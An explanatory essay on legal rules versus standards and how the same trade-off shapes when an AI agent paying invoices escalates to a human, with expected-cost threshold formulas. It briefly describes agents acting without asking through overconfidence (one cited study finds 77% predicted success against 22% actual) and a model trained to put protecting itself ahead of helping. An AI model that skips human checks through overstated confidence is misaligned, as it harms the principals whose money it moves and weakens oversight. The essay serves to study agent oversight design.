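# Micro-directives and the choice between rules and standards, in law and for AI agents

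## Rules, standards and when an AI agent should ask

Lawmakers write most legal commands as rules or standards. They use a rule to settle in advance what people may do, and a standard to name a general quality, such as reasonable care, while leaving someone else to work out what it requires when a case arises. In the United States, tax law consists mostly of rules, as Clermont (2020) observes in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, while antitrust law (the law on cartels and monopolies) relies more on standards, one of which is misleadingly called the Rule of Reason.

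Rules and standards each have familiar faults, and legal scholars have argued for decades about which to use where. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) argued that software would make the choice unnecessary by turning a broad goal into micro-directives, precise commands for one situation each, which reach people when they need them. The same choice now arises for companies that use AI agents, programs that take actions such as paying a bill or changing a file, because somebody has to tell the agents when to stop and ask a human. A company can set a fixed limit, trust the agent's judgement, or have software work out a new limit for each action. The hope is that a new limit each time will suit every case and still be foreseeable, but it may move the judgement into a model that nobody can check.

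### Content before the act, or after it

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. In his example, a law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour on an expressway is a rule because the legislature has already decided which speeds are too high, and a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. A law against driving at an "excessive speed" is a standard because the court must also decide, after the drive, whether the speed was excessive.

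Whether a speed law is a rule or a standard, somebody has to decide what it permits by weighing the time that fast driving saves against the accidents it causes. The two forms differ in who does this, when, and how many times.

Not everyone uses timing to distinguish rules from standards. Clermont finds no agreement among scholars on what separates the two, and thinks the usual distinction works best as "an evocative image". He prefers to sort commands by structure, so that a rule is a checklist of yes-or-no conditions and a standard calls for measurement on one or more scales. The two tests classify the speed laws the same way, but they can differ for software. A program can weigh twenty factors on sliding scales using a formula that its owner fully specified beforehand. That formula is a standard under Clermont's test but a rule under Kaplow's. Since the dispute over micro-directives is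 largely about who knows what before anyone acts, Kaplow's test is more useful here.

Kaplow then compared the costs of rules and standards at three stages. Writing a rule usually costs more, because the lawmaker has to study the problem and commit to an answer, whereas a standard such as a ban on excessive speed takes only a sentence. People then have to find out what the law requires. A driver can read the 55-mile limit on a sign, but under the standard has to guess what a court would later think, or pay a lawyer to guess. Finally, a court has to apply the law to what somebody has done. This usually costs more under a standard, because the court hears argument about traffic, weather and the state of the road instead of looking at a speed reading.

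The difficulty of finding out what the law requires also affects how people behave. A driver who cannot easily learn what "excessive" means will guess, and a court that later works out the ideal speed for that stretch of road is too late to influence the trip. Kaplow therefore argued that people are more likely to follow a rule they can look up than a standard whose content a court fills in later. A standard can influence conduct less than a rule even when it leads to a better verdict.

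Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper overall depends heavily on how often the issue comes up. Kaplow illustrates this with the control of dangerous chemicals. If many firms handle the same common chemical, a regulator who studies it once and publishes a rule spares each firm and court from repeating the study. For a rare chemical, which may come up once or never, a general command to handle dangerous substances with care costs almost nothing to write, and nobody pays for the research unless a case arises. Suppose that settling the content in advance costs $100,000 more than passing a vague law, and saves $50 each time a firm or court would otherwise have to work out the answer. The rule pays for itself after 2,000 cases. At 40 cases a year that would take 50 years, and the chemical might go out of use first.

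Whether a rule is worth writing depends on how many cases are similar enough for one answer to settle them. Courts see many road accidents, but if each combines a different road, driver and hazard, a lawmaker who tries to settle them all beforehand must pay for thousands of small studies. Sometimes no sensible rule can be written, however much the lawmaker spends. Clermont explains that the drafters may know too little, there may be too many possible combinations, or language may be inadequate to express the rule. He also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who attributed the difficulty to people's inability to foresee every combination of facts and to their not having decided what they want in the situations they failed to foresee. Better prediction could help people foresee the facts, but it is less clear that it would help them decide what they want.

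### Detail is a separate matter

The usual complaint against rules is that they fit their purposes badly. A rule is overinclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose and underinclusive when it misses cases within it. A 55-mph speed limit is both, because it penalizes a driver doing 60 on a dry, empty road at noon but allows another to do 50 in thick fog. A court applying a standard that bans excessive speed could acquit the first driver and convict the second.

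Kaplow did not deny that rules can be over- and underinclusive, but he pointed out that the complaint confuses when the law gets its content with how detailed that content is. The critic of the 55-mile limit compares a simple rule with a detailed standard, then blames timing for a difference that comes largely from detail. A legislature could write a detailed rule, with separate limits for rain, fog, darkness, heavy lorries and crowded roads. A court could apply a crude standard, finding a speed excessive whenever the car was overtaking most of the others. The detailed rule would fit the circumstances better than the crude standard, even though the legislature wrote it years before the drive.

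In practice, rules tend to be simpler than standards, mostly because it takes more work to supply detail in advance. Whoever writes a detailed rule has to set a limit for fog on mountain roads whether or not anyone ever drives there in fog, while a court applying a standard decides only the case before it. Detailed rules are also harder to learn. A driver can remember one speed limit, but few would learn a table of forty, and a limit that people don't know loses much of its value as a rule. Cheap computation might change this balance, since a machine can store forty limits, or forty million, and give the driver only the one that applies.

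### What it means for an agent to ask

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines an agent in its policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* as an AI model that decides for itself which steps to take and which tools to use in carrying out a task. Older software followed a fixed script. An agent plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it has finished or needs something from a human. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

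Anthropic's example is an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap or what other limits might apply, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Handing a decision to a human instead of acting is called escalation.

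DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent chooses whether to escalate every time it acts. Whenever it calls a tool, sends a reply or commits a change to a program, it has chosen to go ahead without asking. An instruction about when to ask therefore governs a very large number of small decisions, many of them similar, and Kaplow's reasoning should favour deciding beforehand when the agent should ask.

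An agent that does not ask when it is unsure can repeat the same mistake across thousands of transactions, but one that always asks, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe, never reduces the workload it was supposed to take over. Asking too often can also weaken approval as a safeguard, because users may approve requests without reading them. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune requests out when a task takes dozens of actions and each one needs approval. As a partial remedy, the agent in the company's coding product shows its whole plan at the start for the user to approve, and the user can still step in later.

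Anthropic also tries to train its models to judge when to pause. It reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. These are the company's figures about its own product. They suggest that Claude adjusts how often it asks to the difficulty of the task, but they don't show whether it asks the right questions.

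In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company also weighs rules against judgement. It says that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate the model into behaving badly. But rules do not anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly where they do not fit can do harm. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, but would use firm rules where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgement may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

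Most of this reasoning could also apply to law, but one of Anthropic's reasons for caution about rules is specific to how models learn. The company believes that training a model on even a narrow rule can have broad effects on its character. A model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. This concern applies much less to limits in the software around the model, such as a payment system that won't release money without a human's approval, because those limits don't change the model's training.

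### Three instructions for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the company's orders and past payments, and either pays it or sends it to a person in the accounts department. The company is the principal, and it has to tell the agent when to escalate. It could give the agent any of three instructions.

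The simplest way to tell an agent when to ask is with a rule, such as "ask before any payment above $500." Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a model's instructions might require it to flag any expense over $100. Everyone concerned can predict what the agent will do, and an auditor who knows nothing about AI can check it later against a list of payments. The agent needs no judgement to comply. But the rule is overinclusive, because a rent bill above $500 goes to a human every month even if it has been correct for years. It is also underinclusive, because the agent will pay an invoice for slightly less than $500 from an unknown supplier without asking.

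Another advantage of a fixed limit is that it constrains the principal. Casey, in a talk that Clermont cites, said that a government that commits itself to strict laws beforehand, which is called precommitment, cannot twist them in its own favour once it has seen how events turned out. In the accounts department, precommitment protects the staff who run the agent, because if a payment of $450 goes wrong, nobody can claim afterwards that the agent was under orders to ask about it. Casey added that precommitment also makes evasion easier, because people who know exactly what a law says are better placed to find the loopholes. A dishonest supplier who learns of the $500 limit can send two invoices for $450 instead of one for $900.

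The company could instead write a standard telling the agent to ask when a careful clerk would. This takes one line to write and covers situations that nobody at the company has thought of. A careful clerk would pay the rent without asking, but would stop at a small invoice if the supplier's bank details had changed the day before. The trick with the two invoices might also fail, because a clerk would notice them arriving together. But the company hasn't said what a careful clerk does, so it learns what its instruction meant only by reading the log of what the agent paid. The agent must guess what counts as careful, like the driver who must guess what a court will find excessive. Its guess depends on the notion of carefulness it acquired in training. The reviewer who later judges that guess already knows which payments turned out badly, so a payment that looked ordinary when the agent made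 it may look careless afterwards.

The remaining option is to compute a limit for each invoice. Software estimates how much harm a wrong payment would do and how disruptive it would be to interrupt somebody, then works out how sure the agent must be to pay without asking. If the agent is less sure than that, it asks. The limit is now a level of confidence rather than a sum of money, and it is the nearest thing an agent has to the micro-directives that Casey and Niblett described. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a paper on junior agents that can pass their work to a senior one, describes what moves such a limit. An agent should escalate more readily when errors do more harm, when asking is less trouble, and when whoever it asks is more reliable. The agent could then pay rent to a landlord of ten years with modest confidence, but would need much more to make a first payment to an unknown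 account abroad.

Judges already encounter this kind of reasoning when they decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds until a trial can settle the matter. Clermont thinks the best test is whether the expected cost of wrongly refusing the injunction exceeds the expected cost of wrongly granting it. A judge can compare the two roughly without writing down figures, but a program needs figures, so somebody must supply them or let a model estimate them.

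That makes the computed limit hard to place on Kaplow's line. If the company fixes the formula and all the costs before the invoice arrives, the limit is a very detailed rule. If a model estimates the costs from each invoice, part of the limit's content is settled only when the case arises, as under a standard. Either way, the limit is only as good as the agent's estimate of its own accuracy. An agent that is 95% sure of payments it gets right 80% of the time will go ahead when it should have asked. The computed limit is also harder to predict. Under the $500 rule, the manager in accounts could have said in advance which of tomorrow's invoices would come to her, but now she can find out only by running the software.

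## The argument that micro-directives end the choice

The limit that software calculates for each invoice is modelled on a theory about law in general. Casey and Niblett, law professors in Chicago and Toronto, claimed that micro-directives would offer "the benefits of both rules and standards without the costs of either". They developed the idea over several articles, with examples ranging from road signs to company mergers.

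### From a yield sign to a smart traffic light

In *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019), Casey and Niblett describe a yield sign as a standard, a stop sign as a clumsy rule, and ordinary and smart traffic lights as steps towards a micro-directive. The yield sign leaves drivers to judge whether they need to give way. The stop sign makes everyone stop, even at three in the morning with nobody else in sight. An ordinary traffic light varies its command by the clock, and a smart one also adjusts its signals to traffic data.

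A full micro-directive takes three steps. The lawmaker enacts only a general objective, so the law looks like a standard at first. Software then combines the objective with data about one person's situation and works out what that person should do. When the person needs it, the software sends them a short instruction that they can follow like a rule.

Micro-directives could replace the single speed limit on a roadside sign with a limit on each driver's dashboard, set for that driver, road and moment. The dashboard might show 65 to an experienced driver on a dry afternoon and 45 to a new driver on the same road in the rain. As with the smart traffic light, the full command behind either figure would be a huge set of conditions about traffic, weather, time of day and the distance to other cars. It would be far too long to read at the wheel, so the driver would see only the result.

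Courts have long tried to fit the law to people's circumstances. When they decide whether somebody was negligent, they ask how a reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation, which in theory takes every relevant circumstance into account. Casey and Niblett accept that in practice courts fall far short of this, and that they tailor the law only after the accident. They think cheap data, better prediction and instant communication could now let the law fit people's circumstances before they act.

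### Contracts that fill in their own terms

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *Self-Driving Contracts*, expected micro-directives to spread through private agreements sooner than through legislation. In a self-driving contract, the parties agree only on broad objectives. Software turns these into specific terms when the time comes to perform, using information that arrived after they signed. Casey and Niblett compare the parties to a passenger in a self-driving car, who chooses the destination and leaves the lanes and speeds to the software.

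Car insurance offered an early, partial version of the self-driving contract. Some insurers put a device in customers' cars that recorded how fast, how far and when they drove, and how they braked, and then adjusted the price. The insurer and the driver had agreed on how the price would be set without knowing what it would be. In 2017 these programs changed the price only for later periods, and drivers could opt out. A more advanced contract would tell drivers during the trip how to reduce the risk. Casey and Niblett distinguish self-driving contracts, which automate the writing of the terms but still rely on courts to enforce them, from smart contracts, which automate enforcement, for example by releasing a payment without a bank or court.

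Their example of a merger shows what the software would replace. Two companies each want the other to do whatever will help the deal close, but what helps depends on events neither can foresee. No team of lawyers could list the right action for every possible event. The companies could write a short list and treat it as complete, which gives certainty but can require the wrong action when something unexpected happens. Or they could promise "reasonable efforts" and leave a court to decide later what those were, which leaves them uncertain and may lead to a lawsuit. With a micro-directive, they would agree to close the deal if closing it increased their combined gain, and software would tell each company which steps were worth their cost. A company that ignored those instructions would be in breach.

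Normally the two companies would have to trade the cost of settling details now against the cost of disputing them later. Casey and Niblett think a micro-directive "collapses that tradeoff", because the parties negotiate very little and still commit to definite terms.

Casey and Niblett argue that people already agree to terms they cannot know, odd as that may seem. People sign long contracts without reading them, and when they promise reasonable efforts, they accept whatever a judge later decides that this requires. The comparison is fair as far as ignorance of the terms goes, but a tenant who has not read a lease can still take it to a lawyer, and a party to a lawsuit can argue with the judge before the judge decides what the contract requires. Someone who receives an instruction from a self-driving contract may be able to do neither, unless the parties arranged for it.

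### What has to be true

The argument assumes that predictions will become accurate and easy to make, that commands will reach people in time and in a simple form, and that lawmakers will be able to state their objective precisely in advance. Progress on any one of these could improve ordinary rules or standards, but the choice between them becomes unnecessary only if all three assumptions hold to a high degree.

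Prediction lowers the cost of writing detailed commands. Casey and Niblett divide the cost of drafting a contract into three parts: the cost of thinking of what might happen, of writing down what to do about it, and of negotiating the terms. Software can search past deals for events the parties would have overlooked, and can store far more instructions than people could write. If it can also estimate what each clause is worth to each side, the parties have little left to negotiate except how to divide the gain.

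Micro-directives can replace rules only if the software does better than a fixed limit on unusual days. A fixed limit already works tolerably on ordinary days, so predicting well on average is not enough. But unusual days also have the fewest past cases for the software to learn from.

The software also has to predict consequences, such as how many more accidents would follow if it let a driver go 60 instead of 55. It can't learn this from records in which everybody drove at 55. Casey and Niblett describe a similar problem with software that helps judges decide bail, and suggest that such a system may sometimes need to vary its decisions at random to keep learning. On the road, that would mean giving some drivers a limit that the software's estimates don't support.

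A command can be communicated in time only if it is short enough to follow, as a red light is, and if the facts behind it exist before the person acts. Casey and Niblett claim only that the facts will exist by then in some cases. For example, whether a company car counts as a business expense may depend on how the staff use it over the following year, which can only be guessed on the day of purchase. Somebody would have to settle such a case afterwards, as under a standard. Where people would use advance notice to evade the law, Casey and Niblett would sometimes withhold the command until after the act.

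An AI agent is easier to instruct than a driver. Software can require the agent to be 97.3% sure that a payment is legitimate before any money moves, without converting that figure into a red or green light. The agent's log can also show whether it complied, which makes monitoring easy. But some facts still come too late to guide the agent. For example, the company may learn that an invoice was fake only weeks after paying it.

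Stating the objective may be harder than predicting outcomes or communicating directives. Software told only to minimise accidents would set every speed limit at zero, so the lawmaker also has to give weights to travel time, fuel and pollution before the software can run. A legislature can pass a limit of 55 without choosing these weights, or even agreeing on why it wants a limit.

The weights also have to give acceptable results in situations that nobody considered when choosing them. Hart's point that people have often not decided what they want in such situations applies to weights as much as to rules. A legislature unsure of its weights could let officials or courts adjust them as cases arose. It would then face the old choice between settling the law's content early or late, but the content would be weights instead of speeds.

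### Two meanings of "in advance"

The 55-mile limit has its content from the day the legislature passes it, and drivers can read it from then on. Kaplow could therefore simply ask whether a law gets its content before or after people act. With a micro-directive, the legislature passes the law first and the content comes later. Suppose a legislature adopts an objective in January, and on a wet morning in November a driver's dashboard shows a limit of 48. The figure appears before the driver reaches that stretch of road, so it is a rule on Kaplow's test, even though nobody knew in January what the figure would be.

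Casey and Niblett recognise this double meaning in their discussion of contracts. They imagine the parties sealing the answer to every possible dispute in its own envelope when they sign, and opening an envelope only if its situation arises. The answers are fixed in advance because nobody can change them after signing. The parties also learn them in advance, because they open the right envelope before they perform, whereas a court would fill the gap afterwards. A self-driving contract can therefore look full of gaps to the people signing it but technically have none.

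When the parties sign a self-driving contract, they know the method for setting its terms but not what those terms will be. Casey and Niblett apply this to an old American case, *Sherwood v. Walker*, about the sale of a cow that both sides believed to be barren. Before delivery they found that she was pregnant, the seller refused to hand her over, and the court declined to enforce the sale. Under a self-driving contract, the price might have risen with the news and the sale might have gone ahead. The buyer would have known at signing how the price would be set, but not how much he would have to pay.

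The benefits of rules depend on the answer being fixed or known at different times. A micro-directive can tell people what to do just before they act, which lets them comply without guessing. It can also make later disputes cheaper, as a fixed limit does. A rule can bind the lawmaker too, but only if the answer is fixed from the day the law passes, though nobody needs to know it then. Planning requires somebody to know the answer well before the act, so an answer that arrives at the last minute comes too late.

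Casey and Niblett give the example of a landlord and a tenant who agree that software will set the rent after five years. If the software does this well, they could use it after one year instead, and if it does it well enough, they could let it adjust the rent continuously and never negotiate one at all. Casey and Niblett use the example to show how hard it becomes to say when the two agreed on a price. It also shows a practical problem for the tenant, who knows how the software will set the rent but not whether she will be able to afford it next year.

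Casey and Niblett point out that the parties can ask the software what it would instruct in any hypothetical situation. This would help the tenant somewhat. She could ask what her rent would be if prices in the area rose by 10%, but she would have to describe everything else that affects the rent, and she still would not know whether prices were going to rise.

If the software keeps learning, it is harder to claim that the answers exist when the law passes. A driver could see a limit of 50 in March and 45 in October under the same conditions because the software had learned from the summer's accidents. Casey and Niblett reply in a footnote that the outcome was still predetermined, provided that the conditions include the information from which the software learned. This is true, but it stretches the idea of a fixed answer, because the October limit depended on accidents that had not happened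 when the law passed. Casey and Niblett themselves compare the process to courts updating their precedents. A lawmaker who wanted real commitment could stop the software from learning, but it would then go out of date.

Kaplow treated how detailed a law is as a separate question from when its content is set, so a command tailored to each case can still be a rule. On his terms, the technology makes very detailed rules easy to produce, so rules would become more common.

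Casey might answer that the terms were muddled from the beginning. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, he argued that the distinction between rules and standards has no coherent unifying principle, and that new technology is making this more evident. "In advance" does have two meanings, which hardly mattered when lawmakers wrote a rule's content on the day they passed it. But Kaplow's distinction still works as long as it is clear which moment is meant.

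### The same technology as a case for standards

The law professor John McGinnis and Steven Wasick considered similar technology and favoured standards in their article *Law's Algorithm* (2014). McGinnis summarised it in *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, published in Law & Liberty. He argues that standards let the law evolve as courts apply it to new facts, but leave people unsure what courts will decide. As computers get better at searching past decisions and predicting new ones, people can more easily find out what a standard requires, and the advantage of fixed rules shrinks.

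McGinnis gives the example of Montana, which in the 1990s replaced its numerical speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. This led to much litigation, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it did not give drivers enough notice of what it required. McGinnis suggests that an app in the car could predict what speed would count as reasonable under the law, given the road, the weather and the time of day. Drivers would then have notice, and the speed would still suit the conditions.

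This app and Casey and Niblett's dashboard might show a driver the same number, but its legal effect would differ. The app forecasts what a court would decide. If it shows 70 and the court finds that anything above 65 was unreasonable, a driver who did 70 has broken the law. A micro-directive is itself the law, so a driver who keeps to the number on the dashboard has complied even if the software made a mistake. A number that is too high therefore harms the driver who relied on the app, but under a micro-directive it exposes other people on the road to a danger that the law allowed.

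The two proposals also rely on different savings. Cheap computation lowers the cost of writing detailed commands, which favours rules, and the cost of finding out what a court would do, which favours standards. Both effects fit Kaplow's account of costs, and under that account either could be larger. McGinnis expects an age of "computable standards and dynamic rules", in which people can look up what a standard requires and rules change with conditions.

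In the accounts department, McGinnis's approach would keep the instruction to ask when a careful clerk would, and add software that predicts the reviewer's answer. The reviewer could still disagree, and the software could learn from each disagreement. By contrast, an agent with a computed limit follows its instructions if it stays within that limit, whatever the reviewer thinks of the payment.

### Where older forms of law would survive

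Casey and Niblett expect micro-directives to take over first in fields where software can quickly gather complicated information and turn it into a simple message. They list food and drug safety, securities, tax, workplace safety, consumer protection and police accountability. Tax is a surprising entry because it is also their example of a field where people try hard to evade the spirit of the law, and in such fields Casey and Niblett would consider holding the command back.

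Casey and Niblett expected slower progress in public law than in contracts, because people are more suspicious of constant monitoring by the government. They call some of the doubts about legislating by micro-directive well grounded, a more cautious view than the title of *The Death of Rules and Standards* suggests. A company instructing its own agent avoids most of the difficulty over monitoring, since it already has good reason to record what the agent does.

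Casey and Niblett expect older forms of law to last longest where people disagree about a law's purpose. In criminal sentencing, for example, someone who wants to deter crime and someone who wants to punish it in proportion to guilt would need different data and reach different sentences. Under conventional law, the disagreement can remain unresolved, with each judge applying a somewhat different view, but software cannot run until the purpose is settled. They think this is likely to be the biggest obstacle to personalised law. They also question whether a law is legitimate if nobody can identify its purpose, though they acknowledge the opposing view that variation among judges allows experimentation and helps the law evolve.

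They also describe a shortcut for cases where lawmakers cannot agree on an objective but are broadly content with judges' past decisions. Software could learn from those decisions and issue commands that match them. For example, it could decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. Lawmakers would struggle to weigh tax revenue, unemployment and fairness against each other, but courts have often had to decide the question. The commands would be more consistent than the judges were, but they would reproduce any bias the judges shared and would go wrong if the purpose of the law changed. The law might also stop developing, since few new disputes would reach a court.

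The shortcut doesn't work in areas of law that rarely reach court, because there are too few decisions to learn from. A company would have the same problem if it trained its agent on how the accounts staff had handled past invoices. It might have thousands of decisions about rent, stationery and electricity, but none about an invoice from a supplier that has just gone bankrupt.

Even with plenty of decisions to learn from, a prediction does not settle what to do. Casey and Niblett consider software that finds that 60% of judges would hold a defendant liable. If the software declares the defendant liable, it turns a 60% chance of losing into a certainty, which changes how people settle disputes and how careful they are. If it awards 60% of the damages instead, it departs sharply from existing law. The invoice agent has the same problem when six out of ten clerks would have wanted to be asked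 about a payment. Whether it should ask depends on how much harm a wrong payment would do compared with an interruption, and a count of clerks measures neither.

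## How a threshold is computed for one action

For each invoice, the software computes an escalation threshold. If the agent's chance of being right is below that threshold, the agent must ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give a short formula for the threshold. Their model assigns a loss of c to asking, for the time and effort of the person who answers. Acting has no loss if the agent is right and a loss of w if it is wrong, where w is larger than c.

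### The basic formula

Suppose the agent's chance of being right is p. Its chance of being wrong is then 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × w on average. Asking costs c every time. Asking is therefore cheaper when

c < (1 − p) × w

which rearranges to

p < 1 − c/w

The agent should act when its chance of being right is above 1 − c/w and ask when it is below. At the threshold, the two choices have the same expected loss. Any other threshold would sometimes make the agent ask when acting is better, or act when asking is better. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to w. If a mistake is four times as bad as having to ask, the threshold is 75%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

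The proof assumes perfect calibration, meaning that the probability the agent assigns to being right is the true one. The model also assumes that both costs are known and that the human's answer is always correct.

*Removable Defects* (2026) traces the formula to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 and 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer. In the version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), each case has its own cost of declining, so the threshold is computed separately for each case.

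*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something and, depending on the estimate, did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. It needed one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. Horvitz derived both from the value of each outcome to the user, and noted that they should change with circumstances. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts.

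LookOut's users could also skip the values and choose the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that such a choice still implies a set of values. A company that tells its agent to ask whenever it is less than 95% sure is treating every mistake as 20 times as costly as a question. If a question costs $4, the threshold implies an $80 loss for every mistake, whether the invoice is for $30 or $30,000.

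### Two invoices

Suppose a check by the accounts department takes six minutes of a clerk's time at $40 an hour, so it costs $4. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies when software should pass content-moderation decisions to people, also calculates the cost of human review as time multiplied by an hourly rate.

The agent receives a $900 rent bill from a landlord the company has paid for years. If a wrong payment would lose the whole $900, the threshold is 1 − 4/900, or about 0.996. The agent is 0.9999 sure that the bill is right, so it should pay. Paying has an expected loss of 9 cents, while asking costs $4. Under the fixed $500 limit, the agent would ask every month, and the company would spend $48 a year to prevent about $1 of expected losses.

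The agent next receives a $400 invoice from a supplier whose bank details have just changed. The threshold for paying without asking is 1 − 4/400, or 0.99. The agent is 0.9 sure that the invoice is genuine, so it should ask. Paying has an expected loss of $40, ten times the cost of the check, but the $500 limit would allow the payment.

The suspicious invoice has the lower threshold because it is for less money. The changed bank details lower the agent's chance of being right but don't change the threshold.

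The loss from a wrong payment can be smaller or larger than the invoice amount. If the landlord would return the money, a mistake might cost the company only $50 of staff time, and the threshold would drop to 0.92. The loss could exceed the invoice if, for example, the payment showed a fraudster that the company pays without checking. Someone has to decide which of these consequences to include in the calculation.

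The formula also treats every payment separately. If a fraudster splits a $900 bill into a hundred invoices of $9, the threshold falls from 0.996 for the single bill to 0.56 for each invoice, so an agent that was 60% sure of each would pay them all. The expected loss is $360, which is less than the $400 it would cost to ask about each invoice separately, but a single question about the whole batch might cost little more than $4.

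### When the reported confidence is wrong

Now suppose the agent reports that it is 0.995 sure of the $400 invoice when its true chance of being right is 0.9. That is above the 0.99 threshold, so the agent pays. By the agent's figures, the expected loss is $2, less than the cost of asking, but the real expected loss is still $40. The company is $36 worse off on average than if the agent had asked, even though the formula and both costs were correct.

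DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a consistent bias has the same effect as moving the threshold. An agent that always overstates its chance of being right by 0.095 treats this invoice like an accurate agent with a threshold of 0.895. The expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction, but with these costs overconfidence is more dangerous. An agent that is too sure can lose $400 on a single payment, while one that is too unsure wastes at most $4 on each unnecessary question. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time.

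The agent does not need an exact probability for every invoice because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. The agent would pay the rent bill whether it was 0.998 or 0.9999 sure. But when mistakes cost far more than questions, the threshold is close to 1, and a small error can move the estimate across it. On the $400 invoice, an agent that reports 0.995 instead of 0.985 will pay instead of asking.

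An agent can also be calibrated and still fail to ask about the right invoices. Suppose it handles 1,000 invoices of $400, gives each a 99.2% chance of being right, and 992 are right. This calibrated agent pays them all because 0.992 is above the threshold, and it loses $3,200 on the eight bad ones. If all eight were among 20 invoices with changed bank details, an agent that took the change into account could have asked about those 20 for $80. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the agent's probability and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The Brier score penalizes both miscalibration and ignoring useful information.

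The company could avoid relying directly on the agent's confidence. *LLM Performance Predictors* uses a learned score and picks the cutoff that works best on held-out cases. If the score runs too high, the cutoff will be higher to match. But the cutoff suits the costs used to choose it, so invoices of very different sizes might need different cutoffs. *Removable Defects* also cites a 2016 proof by Cortes and colleagues that, when the acting model is restricted, the best rule for asking is not a threshold on that model's own confidence. The estimate then has to come from a separate function.

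### A task in several steps

An agent checking an invoice might fetch the order, compare prices, look for a delivery note and search past payments, and it could ask for help at any point. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* gives a threshold for multi-step tasks like this. The helper in the paper is a stronger AI model, but the calculation would work the same way if the helper were a clerk.

Suppose the agent has finished step t of a task with T steps, and currently puts its chance of ending up right at b. Asking now costs γ, the price of handing over. There is also some risk that the helper gets the answer wrong. If the helper is right with probability q and a wrong answer loses L, the total expected cost of asking is γ + (1 − q)L. If the agent finishes alone, it pays κ for each of the remaining T − t steps and is wrong with probability 1 − b, so the expected cost is (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. Asking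 is cheaper when b is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here γ and L correspond to c and w in the basic formula. If the helper is always right and no steps remain, then q is 1, the last term is zero, and the threshold is again 1 − c/w.

For the $400 invoice with a $4 check, if the clerk judges 97% of such invoices correctly (q = 0.97), the threshold at the last step is 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96. An agent that is 97.5% sure should then pay because it is more reliable than the clerk, though it would have asked under the basic formula. If users approve requests without reading them, q falls and asking is worth less. Ten remaining steps at 5 cents each would raise the threshold by only about 0.001.

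The formula assumes the helper is equally reliable on every task, but helpers often fail on the same hard cases as the agent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* tested a small model and a larger one on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 81% of them, but only 54 of the 97 that the small one had failed, or 56%. Using 0.81 for q would overstate the value of asking on the tasks where the agent most needs help.

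The agent's own chance of being right changes as it works, and the paper uses Bayes' rule to update it. Suppose the odds that this invoice is genuine are 450 to 1, based on past invoices. The agent then finds the changed bank details, which are 50 times as common among false invoices as among genuine ones. The odds fall to 9 to 1, which is the probability of 0.9 in the example above. Each further finding multiplies or divides the odds in the same way, provided the findings are independent. If a fraudster has forged both a letter and a delivery note, counting them as separate evidence that the invoice is genuine would make the agent too confident.

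This threshold comes from comparing asking now with finishing alone. It leaves out the option of taking one more step before deciding, which may settle the doubt for a few cents. To include that option, software can work backwards from the last step, where there is nothing more to learn and the simple comparison holds. For the step before, it compares the cost of asking at once with the average cost of taking one more step and then making the better choice. Repeating this for each earlier step gives every step its own threshold.

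The difference was large in the paper's simulation, where each task had 40 steps, the agent was right 60% of the time and the helper 90%. The simple threshold started at 0.828, above the agent's initial 0.6, so the agent handed over 62% of the tasks after a single step and 68% in all. The best schedule kept the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75. With this schedule, the agent handed over only 40% of the tasks, and final answers were right 96.0% of the time instead of 93.4%, at lower cost. But the simulation was built to satisfy the paper's assumptions, and the test on programming tasks used one constant threshold, so the paper doesn't show whether the schedule helps with real models.

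In the paper, only a wrong final answer causes a loss, but an agent that pays invoices can cause one partway through its task. If it sends the money at step six of ten, its last useful chance to ask comes before step six, so the calculation has to end there.

Sometimes the helper's answer is correct but doesn't settle what to do. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by valuing each question separately. A language model estimates how likely each reply is and how it would change the agent's beliefs, and the method calculates how much better the agent's best action would be on average. The agent asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting the cost of asking, and acts if no question is worth its cost. For the $400 invoice, a question that removed all uncertainty would be worth $40, the expected loss it prevents. Asking whether the supplier has a new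 office would be worth nothing if the agent would do the same whatever the answer.

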